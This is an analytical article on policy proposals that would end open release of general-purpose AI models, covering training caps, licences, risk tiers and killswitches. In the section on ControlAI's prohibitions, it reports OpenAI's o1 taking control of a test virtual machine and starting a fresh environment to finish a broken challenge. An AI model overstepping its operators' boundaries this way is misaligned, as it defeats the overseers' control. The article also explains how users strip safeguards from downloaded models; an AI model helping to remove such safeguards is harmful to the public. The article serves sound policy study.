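# Proposals to end the open release of general-purpose AI models

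## Open weights and three ways a rule can end their release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can copy, run and modify it. Some proposals for restricting AI would leave no open-weight models that are general-purpose, meaning able to do a wide range of tasks, including many they weren't specifically trained for. Others would allow only general-purpose open-weight models that are far weaker than the best models. The main proposals are *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI; *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre; and the treaty texts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025. The main fear behind them is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Few of these texts forbid open weights outright. In most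 of them, open release would end because of another provision, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model.

### Weights and hosted access

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the text a user enters. Training is the expensive process that sets the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and much of the code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, so "open source" is usually the wrong name for it. But they can still run or change the model without the training data.

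The files are large. The model card for *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token (a word or a piece of one). Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format, so a copy takes up roughly 1.5 terabytes and needs about twenty data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. A company or a well-funded criminal group can manage that, but most hobbyists can't run the largest models. They do get similar capabilities after a short delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI of a year or less before.

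The alternative to publishing a model's weights is hosted access, in which the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users send in text and get text back. The company can refuse a customer, replace a failed safeguard, or switch the model off. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and set July 27 for releasing the weights. Until then, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. While K3 was only hosted, that decision shut out every would-be customer. Once the weights are out, any firm with the hardware can serve K3 to anyone, and Moonshot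 cannot recall the copies.

Releasing a model's weights also lets users remove its safeguards. A hosted model usually has filters around it and is trained to refuse certain requests, and the company maintains both. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the filters and train the model to stop refusing. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes that users who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts. Özcan and colleagues say such retraining takes minimal cost and effort, and add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it for something harmless. Licence terms are a poor substitute for safeguards. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but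 Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

### Training, post-training and the FLOP scale

Most of the plans measure models by the work that went into training them. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. (The speed of hardware is a different quantity, FLOP per second.) For a language model there is a standard approximation, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, uses to compare small open models:

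$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the total training FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to correct the weights. In models like K3, which use only part of the network for each token, $N$ counts only the active parameters. For OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

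The figures that matter for these plans run from 10^22 to 10^27, and each step is ten times the one before. The most useful reference point is GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25. The table adds one model for each of the other steps up to 10^26. *UberWeb* provides the estimate for Llama-3.2-1B, and Epoch provides those for DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, though it labels the Grok 4 figure speculative.

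| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.4 × 10^22 | open weights |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | hosted |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 4.0 × 10^24 | open weights |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | hosted |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | hosted |

A limit of 10^27 would therefore sit at about twice Grok 4.

Training FLOP are only a rough guide to a model's ability, and they become less reliable over time because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of training. A fixed FLOP threshold therefore lets through better models every year. DeepSeek-R1 took about a fifth of the computation of the first GPT-4, yet it scores 142 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with GPT-4's 126.

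Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much compute K3's training used. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese account of how the company trained it, notes that Moonshot disclosed neither the number of training tokens nor the hours of processor time. By the formula, a model with 104 billion active parameters takes about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP per training token, so K3 would have passed 10^24 FLOP after 1.6 trillion tokens and 10^25 after 16 trillion. Alibaba trained even its small Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, so K3 is almost certainly above 10^24 and probably above 10^25.

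Post-training, which is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or add abilities, also complicates any count of training FLOP. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the K3.1 Pro model of October 2026 as K3 with much more post-training and no new base model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%. A rule that counted only the original training run would treat K3 and K3.1 Pro as the same model.

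Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It lets a developer acquire abilities without repeating all the computation that first produced them. The owner of a hosted model can try to detect customers who collect its outputs for this purpose and cut them off, but the developer of an open model can't do this to people who run their own copies. Inference means running a trained model. It doesn't add to the training total, so a limit on training doesn't apply to it unless the rule covers it separately.

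### Three kinds of rule

The most direct way to end open release is to ban publishing weights. A developer could still train any model and sell access to it, but could not put the weights online. Such a ban is meant to prevent misuse by strangers. It does very little about superintelligence, because the developers of the strongest models already keep their weights private and could go on building bigger models. That is probably the main reason plans motivated by fear of superintelligence don't rely on it.

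A training cap is a legal limit on the total FLOP that may go into training a model. It need not mention weights, because it bars new models above the limit whether they would be hosted or open. Developers may still release the weights of models below the limit, unless another provision stops them. How much open release survives depends almost entirely on the level of the cap. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out K3, while one at 10^27 would have ruled out none of the models in the table. A cap also cannot undo the release of models that people have already downloaded.

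A rule can also end open release by setting a safety condition that a downloadable model cannot meet. For example, a law might require a developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model. A hosted model can meet that condition, but an open one fails by definition. Another law might require a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. For a hosted model, the argument has to cover one system under the developer's control. For an open model, it has to cover every version that anyone might make from the weights, and with present techniques nobody knows how to write that argument for a highly capable model. If researchers found a way to make weights resist retraining, an open model might satisfy the safety-case law, but it would never satisfy the shutdown law. A licensing system can work in either way, depending on what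 the regulator requires before granting a licence.

The plans rely mostly on training caps and safety conditions. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is sympathetic to AI safety, says that a few groups have proposed policies that are "contingently incompatible" with open-weight AI, and that these groups present the loss as collateral damage. That seems a fair description of the intent, which matters little in practice to someone who wants to download a model but greatly affects how the rules could change. A government can raise a cap, and a developer may one day meet a safety condition, without anyone having to revisit a decision about openness itself.

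### Narrow models open, general models controlled

An obvious compromise is to leave narrow models open and put controls on general ones. A narrow model does a fixed and limited set of tasks, such as predicting the structures of proteins, and much of the scientific value of open release comes from such models. Controls on general models could still allow open release. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a developer may publish even an advanced model once it has credible evidence that the risks are manageable. The plans leave room for narrow models, but they either limit the open release of general models to weak ones or rule it out.

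The rejection rests on the objection that anyone can modify an open model after its release. Suppose a rule permits an open general model provided that it refuses to write malware. The developer complies, the regulator tests the model, and the weights go online. The test result then describes one version among many because, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, anybody in the world can download the weights and retrain the AI to hack. On this view, an open general model can be retrained to do whatever the rules forbid. A protein-structure model may be dangerous within its own field, but cheap retraining will not enable it to hack or commit fraud, since it has no general ability to redirect. A developer also cannot make a general model narrow by selling it as a coding assistant and training it to decline everything else.

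The strength of the objection depends on what the modifier wants to do. Removing a refusal is cheap because the ability is already in the weights, but adding an ability the model lacks is harder. The jump from K3 to K3.1 Pro shows that post-training can do it, but Moonshot is a leading laboratory and ran reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) across hundreds of domains, which is well beyond someone with twenty rented processors.

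This suggests that developers could leave the dangerous material out of training, so that there is less to unlock. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cyberattacks before the open release. Constantin reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the exploitation tasks, against 81% for the one Moonshot published. The reduction is modest, and the published model still far outperforms its predecessor. General skill at programming carries over to attacking programs, and it's hard to see how a developer could filter out the skill at attacking without harming the skill at programming.

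### How far open models are behind

The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* recounts how K3 set off a public dispute in the United States over whether the government should restrict open weights. K3.1 Pro then overtook K3, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the publication of its weights in early November.

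The newest estimate of the gap, dated December 3, comes from Raschka (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open model's score on a common index. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows even when nobody releases anything. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the other 29 days passed afterwards. Measured at release, K3 was 95 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was 71, which shows no clear trend. About three months is a reasonable figure for general ability, though, as Raschka also notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept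 private.

The gap between open and closed models is longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that the top open model on Epoch's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level of closed models six to seven months earlier. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap is widening again.

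A model six months behind the frontier is still quite capable. Epoch also reports that GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

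## A Narrow Path: licences for training, computing and use

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 as a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. Andrea Miotti, the group's founder and director, explained the reasoning soon afterwards in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Miotti expected superintelligence within three to fifteen years if nobody intervened, and human extinction as the default result. Other AI development would continue under the plan, and Miotti thought machines would take over most labour even without superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre endorses the plan in *Keep the Future Human*.

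### Twenty years, three phases

The plan has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, sets rules to stop anyone building superintelligence. Phase 1, Stability, adds an international system to keep competition between countries from weakening the rules. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists develop a theory of intelligence good enough to predict an AI system's abilities before anyone builds it. With that theory, developers could build very powerful AI that remains a tool.

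The 20 years is a design target, not a calculated figure. Miotti calls it a "forcing function" because it makes planners ask whether a set of measures would hold for that long, and not just whether it would help a little. The length also allows for how slowly governments create institutions, though Miotti knows people who think it is too short.

ControlAI wants these rules to be law because it does not trust companies to keep voluntary commitments. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, 28 governments agreed to intervene in AI development that poses severe risks. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI's 2025 brief for any government, objects that company commitments nevertheless remain voluntary. Miotti argues that company leaders acknowledge a risk of extinction and, like everyone else, have an incentive to avoid it, yet they keep building. Even if one company found a way to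 control superintelligence, it could not make its rivals use it. The same reasoning applies especially to open weights, since restraint by most developers achieves little if another publishes its model.

### What the licences require

ControlAI restated the plan's licences several times in 2025, most fully in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025). It sent the response to the White House that March, while the Trump administration was preparing its AI Action Plan. The response asks Congress to turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator, with commissioners from both parties and funding from fees paid by the companies. The regulator would issue three licences.

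| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | a detailed plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risk |
| Compute | cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s | hardware tracking and identity checks on customers |
| Application | developers who build applications on a licensed model | declared purposes and sectors; modified models must still comply with the safety rules |

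The training threshold is a little under half the computing power estimated to have been used to train GPT-4. A company that satisfies the regulator may exceed it, so it isn't a cap on training.

The compute threshold measures speed. One Nvidia H100 chip manages roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so the licence would start at about 100 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is hardware that performs like one H100). Suppose someone kept a data centre just under that limit and used it to train a large model in secret. Reaching the training threshold would take

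$$\frac{10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 3.2\ \text{years}$$

and in practice much longer, because training never keeps the chips at full speed. The two thresholds therefore fit together quite well as a defence against secret training.

The training and computing licences do much less to control the use of a finished model. A group running a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 on about twenty of its own chips would stay far below the compute threshold, and no cloud provider would check who its members were, so control over use has to come from the application licence.

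### Why a public download fails the application licence

A company might train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP under a training licence and want to put the weights online.

Anyone who builds an application on that model has to apply to the regulator and declare the purposes and sectors it is for. Approval is automatic if the application closely resembles one that already has a licence and adds no significant capability, but the developer still has to apply. When the weights are on a public website, people can download them without giving a name, so the company can't tell the regulator who has the model, and the regulator receives declarations only from those who choose to make them.

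Modification makes this worse, because the regulator can't check an altered model without knowing that someone has altered it. It has to check that such models remain safe, especially if they have become more capable. A company that hosts a model and offers fine-tuning can record every version because the work happens on its own servers, but it can't record the fine-tuning that people do at home on a downloaded copy. Even someone who believes a change is harmless has to report it to get the automatic approval, whereas free modification means that nobody has to report changes.

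ControlAI would give an AI Safety Board the power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application. The company could shut down its own service but not the downloaded copies of the model.

None of ControlAI's 2025 licensing documents mentions open weights. The licences seem to rule out open release, but that is an inference a lawyer could dispute. Read literally, they require whoever builds an application to apply for a licence, so a company that published its weights might break no rule while thousands of downloaders did. Someone who only ran the model privately might not count as building an application at all. However, the regulator approves the company's plan for managing deployment risks before training starts, and it seems very unlikely to approve a release that would make its own application licence unenforceable.

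The company could send the weights only to named firms that hold application licences, and those firms could run and adapt the model under supervision. This would preserve some of the commercial value of having the weights, but the model would no longer be open in the usual sense.

ControlAI's US edition of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* gives a further reason for the application licence. Some members of Congress would prefer to regulate AI sector by sector, and ControlAI worries that an unscrupulous company could then build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use. With an open general-purpose model, this evasion takes no effort, because a hospital could download the model for medical notes with all the proper approvals and a criminal could download the same file.

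### Smaller models

The application licence covers only applications of a licensed model, so the licences alone would not stop developers from publishing general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Two other parts of the scheme affect how much freedom developers would have to do so.

One is a test of ability. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti proposes giving AI systems the same tasks as human remote workers. If a system outperforms the workers, the regulator would treat it as though it had crossed the compute threshold, however much compute its training used. This is a sensible response, because developers get more capability from the same compute every year. An open model could therefore lose its exemption by outperforming the workers. The 2025 documents keep the idea by having the regulator oversee models above certain "general intelligence benchmarks", but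 they don't name a benchmark or a score.

The other part is a set of four prohibitions, which apply to models of every size.

### The four prohibitions

The simplest ban is the one on superintelligent AIs. It prohibits any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, whether the developer hosts the system or publishes it.

"Unbounded" AIs are systems without a safety case, which ControlAI describes here as a robust argument for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern. Such an argument is easy to make for narrow models. Miotti's examples are AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and a network trained only on images of cancer. Their developers can be fairly confident that neither will hack anything. Miotti thinks developers could also make a safety case for a general system. They might show, for instance, that it cannot help with chemical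 weapons because its training data contained no chemistry and it had not learned any indirectly.

That argument works for a hosted model, but if the weights are public, somebody else can add the chemistry. The developer would have to show that adding it is too difficult or that the result would still be too weak to matter. That may be true of a small model, but it becomes less plausible as models improve. So for open general-purpose models, the ban on unbounded AIs is probably a tighter limit than the 10^25 threshold. How much tighter is unclear, because ControlAI leaves the list of worrying capabilities to the regulator. Miotti mentions help with biological weapons and classified nuclear information as typical entries.

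The ban on breakout covers AI systems that escape the environment their operators assigned to them. It also covers access to outside systems that the operator has authorised, if the regulator considers that access too broad to be safe. Miotti's example is a test that OpenAI ran on its o1 model in 2024. The model had to solve a computer security challenge that turned out to be broken. It gained control of the virtual machine running the challenge, started a fresh environment and solved the challenge there. It never left the server, but it crossed a boundary that the testers had set. A company that hosts a model can set and monitor such boundaries, but each person who downloads an open model sets their own. Some will connect the model to all their systems, so the original developer can promise very little about where the copies will operate.

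The last prohibition, on AIs improving AIs, is the most ambitious. ControlAI introduced the term "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people, to keep the prohibition from covering ordinary software. Miotti gives the example of GPT-4 considerably helping to develop GPT-5 as a clear violation. Using AI to design chips or transcribe a meeting would be allowed, and courts would settle the cases in between.

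The term narrows the ban less than it seems to, because every large language model is a found system. Miotti conceded that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their companies' models to speed up work on the next ones. In 2026, Leahy and Alfour wrote in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for ControlAI, that AI handles a majority of software development tasks. Read strictly, the ban would now forbid the normal way of building a model. It would also seem to forbid distillation, a common use of open models. ControlAI doesn't discuss the point.

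A developer that breaks a prohibition could lose its licences, and the regulator could delete its AI systems and prosecute it. *A Narrow Path* itself proposes penalties as severe as dissolving a company and auctioning its assets. Deletion works only against a hosted model. Prosecution might deter a company from publishing a model, but that depends on whether the company is held responsible for what others do to the model, which the 2025 documents don't specify.

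### The international phase

When the interviewer asked whether the plan's non-proliferation rules would limit open release, Miotti answered that "sufficiently powerful AI systems" cannot spread across the planet without anyone governing them. Miotti argued that the world's eight billion people include terrorists, sociopaths and others who simply want to hurt people, and that once they have such a system, somebody has to find a way to take it back. Miotti did not say how capable a system must be for this to apply. The stated principle restricts the release of dangerous systems but does not ban open weights as such.

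Miotti also claims that restricting release protects privacy, because governments can leave homes alone if dangerous AI is kept in a few large data centres that they can inspect. Once it is in every house, they can prevent disaster only by watching every house. This is a good reply to people who see the plan as a step towards global surveillance, if the restriction comes early enough.

The plan borrows its enforcement methods from nuclear arms control. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would track computing hardware and check that countries were enforcing their licences. Computing power takes the place of uranium, since advanced chips are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers. The comparison is fairly convincing for training but weak for finished weights, because weights, unlike uranium, can be copied any number of times, so a thief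 can take them without leaving the owner with less.

The plan would also limit the total computing power of each data centre. Miotti calls the limit "pretty high" but gives no figure in the interview. The limit is meant to set the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to train a forbidden model after deciding to cheat. A government that secretly wanted a larger model would first have to smuggle in more chips, which would give other countries time to notice. When the interviewer suggested spreading the work over a hundred data centres, Miotti replied that slow connections between sites make this inefficient and that monitoring and sanctions would have to deal with any remaining attempts.

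More advanced research would continue only at an international laboratory called GUARD (Global Unit for AI Research and Development). Private companies could not work at the same level. GUARD would share the benefits with the countries that sign, once it had shown the results to be safe.

Even then, open release might not return. Miotti imagines a successor to AlphaFold that covers most of chemistry and biology. Its operators could control it completely, and it would have no goals of its own, but people could misuse it to help create new pathogens. GUARD might therefore give such a system only to the governments of member countries. This weakens the idea that narrow models can always stay open, because a narrow model, though easy to bound, may still be too dangerous to release to everyone.

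### Criticism of the definitions and incentives

In June 2025 Apart Research, which organises short research competitions on AI safety, held one to find weaknesses in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* preserves the summary of one entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T. The entry argues that the plan's policies contain vague definitions and that its policies on capabilities are not technically sound. It also argues that states need stronger incentives to sign, that the licensing system is inequitable, and that the plan makes no provision for unforeseen events. The reviewer agreed that Phase 0 gives countries too little reason to join.

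This was quick work by one participant, but ControlAI's own documents support the complaint about definitions. Surpassing human intelligence "in general tasks" could mean beating an average person at most things or beating every expert at everything. In the brief for any government, an AI must not *be able to* escape its environment, while in the White House submission it must not escape, which is a much easier condition to meet. ControlAI's US brief states the rule on unbounded AIs backwards, permitting them only when nobody can make a safety case. This is obviously a slip, and the White House submission states the rule correctly, but a developer facing prosecution would want to know which wording counts.

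The complaint about equity is linked to open weights, a connection the summary omits. Universities and small firms that can't afford to train a large model now download one. Under the licences, they would need permission from a company as well as from the regulator.

Miotti had already answered the question of incentives in 2024 by pointing to GUARD, but countries would receive its benefits in Phase 1, after accepting the restrictions. The sprint entry proposes oversight starting with chip manufacture, and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them are advanced enough. It admits that even these measures would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A separate critique doubts that the plan's regulators could stay independent in China. ControlAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the sprint entry.

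### ControlAI's position in 2026

Leahy and Alfour's essay addresses the problem of getting countries to join, but in response to a different debate, between some American campaigners who wanted to stop the construction of data centres and opponents who wanted to free AI companies from regulation. Leahy and Alfour reject both positions and call for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence.

Its main objection to a data-centre ban is that companies could use the data centres they already have, build abroad, or put the money into better algorithms. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 originally and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. Part of that fall must come from cheaper hardware, but better algorithms can still reduce the computing a model needs. This also counts against the fixed threshold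 in ControlAI's own training licence, so the test that compares models with remote workers matters more.

The other objection is that the ban would disarm the United States while China carried on. In reply, Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", which include computing power and the AI systems already in circulation. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if it has to act alone. They would restrict precursors through agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined, with export controls, sanctions and tariffs against those that break the rules.

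This order differs from the one ControlAI proposed in 2025, when it asked the United States to set up its regulator first and then persuade other countries to accept equivalent rules. Requiring an American licence for every model above 10^25 FLOP would restrict precursors before any other country had agreed to do so. The two positions can both hold, however, because a licence is not a ban and Leahy and Alfour firmly oppose deregulation. The essay does not mention the three licences. ControlAI probably still favours licensing in some form, but the scheme is no longer central to its case, and it would be wrong to treat the 2025 thresholds as its settled policy.

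The essay is harsher on open release than any of the licensing documents. Leahy and Alfour say American AI companies have damaged national security by, among other things, releasing open-source software, and they compare the companies' openness to letting Lockheed Martin publish the details of the F-35 fighter. They also object to companies giving everyone hosted access to models that can hack, behind "superficial guardrails". However, they propose no specific rule for open weights.

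## Keep the Future Human: risk tiers and a ceiling on computation

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a hard limit on computation, heavy liability for the most dangerous systems, and safety rules that get stricter as a system becomes more capable. ControlAI would instead have a regulator license most advanced AI. The essay, published in March 2025, is a personal work but is compatible with the Future of Life Institute's positions. Aguirre aims to stop companies from building machines that can replace people outright, while leaving them free to build nearly everything else.

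### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

AGI usually stands for artificial general intelligence, a term whose meaning researchers have never agreed on. Aguirre suggests reading it as autonomous general intelligence, because he thinks the danger lies in systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the world, without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it is broad enough to be general-purpose and can learn new tasks. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

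AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-4 only in generality. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from the end of 2024, has both but lacks autonomy, because it still needs a person to direct it. When Aguirre was writing, only humans had all three, and a machine that had them could do a person's whole job instead of helping with it. Aguirre also thinks nobody could control such a machine once it passed human ability, because it would have its own goals and people could not predict what it would do.

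If one property is missing, people keep some control over the system. They can predict the scope of a narrow system, and they take the actions themselves when a system is passive. Aguirre calls such systems Tool AI and, in the chapter *Engineering the future*, expects them to deliver almost everything people want from AI, though more slowly. Aguirre compares Tool AI, which can still hurt people, to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

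*Keep the Future Human* acknowledges in a footnote to the same chapter that the properties are hard to separate, because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. An extremely general and capable system, for example, may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. A developer could train a model to be bad at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. But anyone with the weights can try to reverse that training, so the problem is worse for open models than for hosted ones.

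### Reporting, caps and liability

The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes four measures, and the essay's *Appendixes* give the details. Under the mildest, developers would report to a government agency how much computation they used for any model above 10^25 FLOP of training or 10^18 FLOP/s of running speed (about 1,000 H100-equivalents). Good-faith quarterly estimates would be enough at first. Later, each output would carry a cryptographic record of the computation behind it.

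The caps are a hundred times higher, at 10^27 FLOP of training and 10^20 FLOP/s of inference. Both pairs of figures give the same time:

$$\frac{10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{18}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = \frac{10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{20}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

So a cluster at the speed limit, working perfectly, would reach the matching training limit in about four months.

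The cap on inference exists because a finished model can do more if it runs faster or thinks for longer. By Aguirre's estimate, GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s to match the speed of human thought. Newer reasoning models need far more. o3 probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question of the ARC-AGI puzzle test, which a competent person answers in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching that pace would take about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the full amount the cap allows. At the efficiency of early 2025, the cap would have let a system like o3 reason about as fast as a person but not hundreds of times faster.

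The United States would first ask every company that does business there, or uses American chips, to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. An international agency would later take over and could raise or lower the cap. Aguirre thinks enforcement is practical because ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced chips and TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

Liability is meant to work while governments are still writing the rules. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Companies that create or host a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove fault. Liability would be joint and several, so each responsible company would be answerable for the full harm and the companies would settle their shares among themselves. Executives and board members could be personally liable for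 gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could order a company to stop dangerous training.

This would seriously deter open release. The company that published such a model would be liable for harm that strangers did with copies it could not monitor, and strict liability does not extend to end users. Any firm that hosted a modified version would share the liability, but a criminal running a copy at home could rarely pay damages.

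Several safe harbours return a developer to ordinary fault-based liability. A developer can claim one if the model is weak, narrow or passive, or if it is guaranteed to be safe and controllable. Another covers models that stay below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so no higher than 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for operation. The developer needs only credible compute figures to claim this one, while the others require a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor.

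### The tiers

The fourth measure is a set of tiers, which in most cases depend on how many of the three properties are strong.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | weak in all three | nothing | nothing |
| RT-1 | strong in one | nothing | possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | strong in two | registration with the developer's national authority | a safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level, and independent audits |
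| RT-3 | strong in all three | official approval of a safety and security plan | a safety case guaranteeing that the risk stays within set bounds; the system must also be secure against hacking and misuse, controllable, aligned with human values and fitted with a killswitch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | above 10^27 FLOP of training or 10^20 FLOP/s of inference | prohibited | prohibited |

The prohibition in RT-4 lasts until countries agree to lift the cap.

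The tiers first appeared a month earlier, with stricter conditions, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). The institute required a mathematical proof that an RT-3 system would never resist being turned off, which nobody can yet provide for a large neural network, while Aguirre accepts a safety case. The institute also required government safety audits for everything in RT-1, where it placed GPT-3. Aguirre requires a safety case in that tier only if the risk and the use warrant it. This change helps open models a good deal, because even a small language model is general and so can't be in RT-0. Under the institute's version, its developer would have needed an audit in every country where people could use it.

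### What open weights would have to pass

Aguirre addresses open weights in a footnote to the passage on risk assessment. In it, he says that open-weight models must meet the same safety criteria as other models, and that assessors must assume people will remove any guardrail they can from a widely available model. Assessors must also expect closed models to spread unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure.

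None of this bans open weights, but Aguirre says elsewhere that avoiding misuse will require "strong restrictions" on what developers can release to the public, like those on details of nuclear and explosive technology. The restrictions can't last forever, because AI is software and any useful ability will probably spread eventually. Aguirre wants society to have defences ready before that happens.

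An ordinary open release fails RT-3 because of the killswitch, however well the model behaves in tests. A company that hosts a model can put the switch on its own servers. If it publishes the weights instead, it might include a program that stops the model on a signal, but people who download the weights can run them with a different program on their own computers. If the developer trains the model itself to stop on command, further training can remove that behavior. Assessors must assume that someone will disable the switch. It would be nearly as hard to show that an openly released model is robust to malicious use.

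RT-2 does not require a killswitch, so a general model with expert skills but little autonomy might pass. In the safety case, the developer would have to show that even someone who removed the guardrails and retrained the model for a bad purpose could not do major harm with it, or at least that the chance of such harm was below the authorised level.

The tier requires national authorities to approve the safety case "wherever the model can be used". A hosting company can block users in a country that has not given approval, but people can use a downloaded model anywhere. Read literally, the requirement would therefore allow a single country's refusal to stop the release of a downloadable model.

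The definition of autonomy also disadvantages open models. Aguirre's version includes systems that someone can easily make autonomous, a phrase missing from the institute's version. A chatbot that only answers questions becomes an agent when someone connects it to a program that carries out its answers and reports back. A hosting company can watch for this and cut the customer off, but the publisher of an open model can't. Users can also retrain an open model to plan better. A model might therefore belong in RT-2 while it is hosted and move up to RT-3 when its weights are released.

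Recent open models are hard to classify as passive. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built its working attacks on Firefox autonomously. It is debatable whether the model also matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, but it is probably near the boundary of RT-3.

That leaves RT-1 as the main tier for open general-purpose models, with abilities around those of the original GPT-4. The tiers use human experts, not the best current AI, as the benchmark for intelligence, so the limit on open models would not rise as closed models improved. The plan therefore would not allow open models to keep advancing a year behind the frontier.

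Supporters of open weights reply that closing them leaves AI in the hands of a few companies. Aguirre shares the worry about concentrated power but doubts that open models would reduce it much, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. The comparison is only partly convincing, because although Google dominates Android, much of the code is open and other firms have built their own systems from it. Aguirre would prefer public or non-profit AI developers, and assistants with a legal duty to their users. Those might share the benefits fairly well, but they would not let users change a model without permission.

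### Putting the killswitch in the chip

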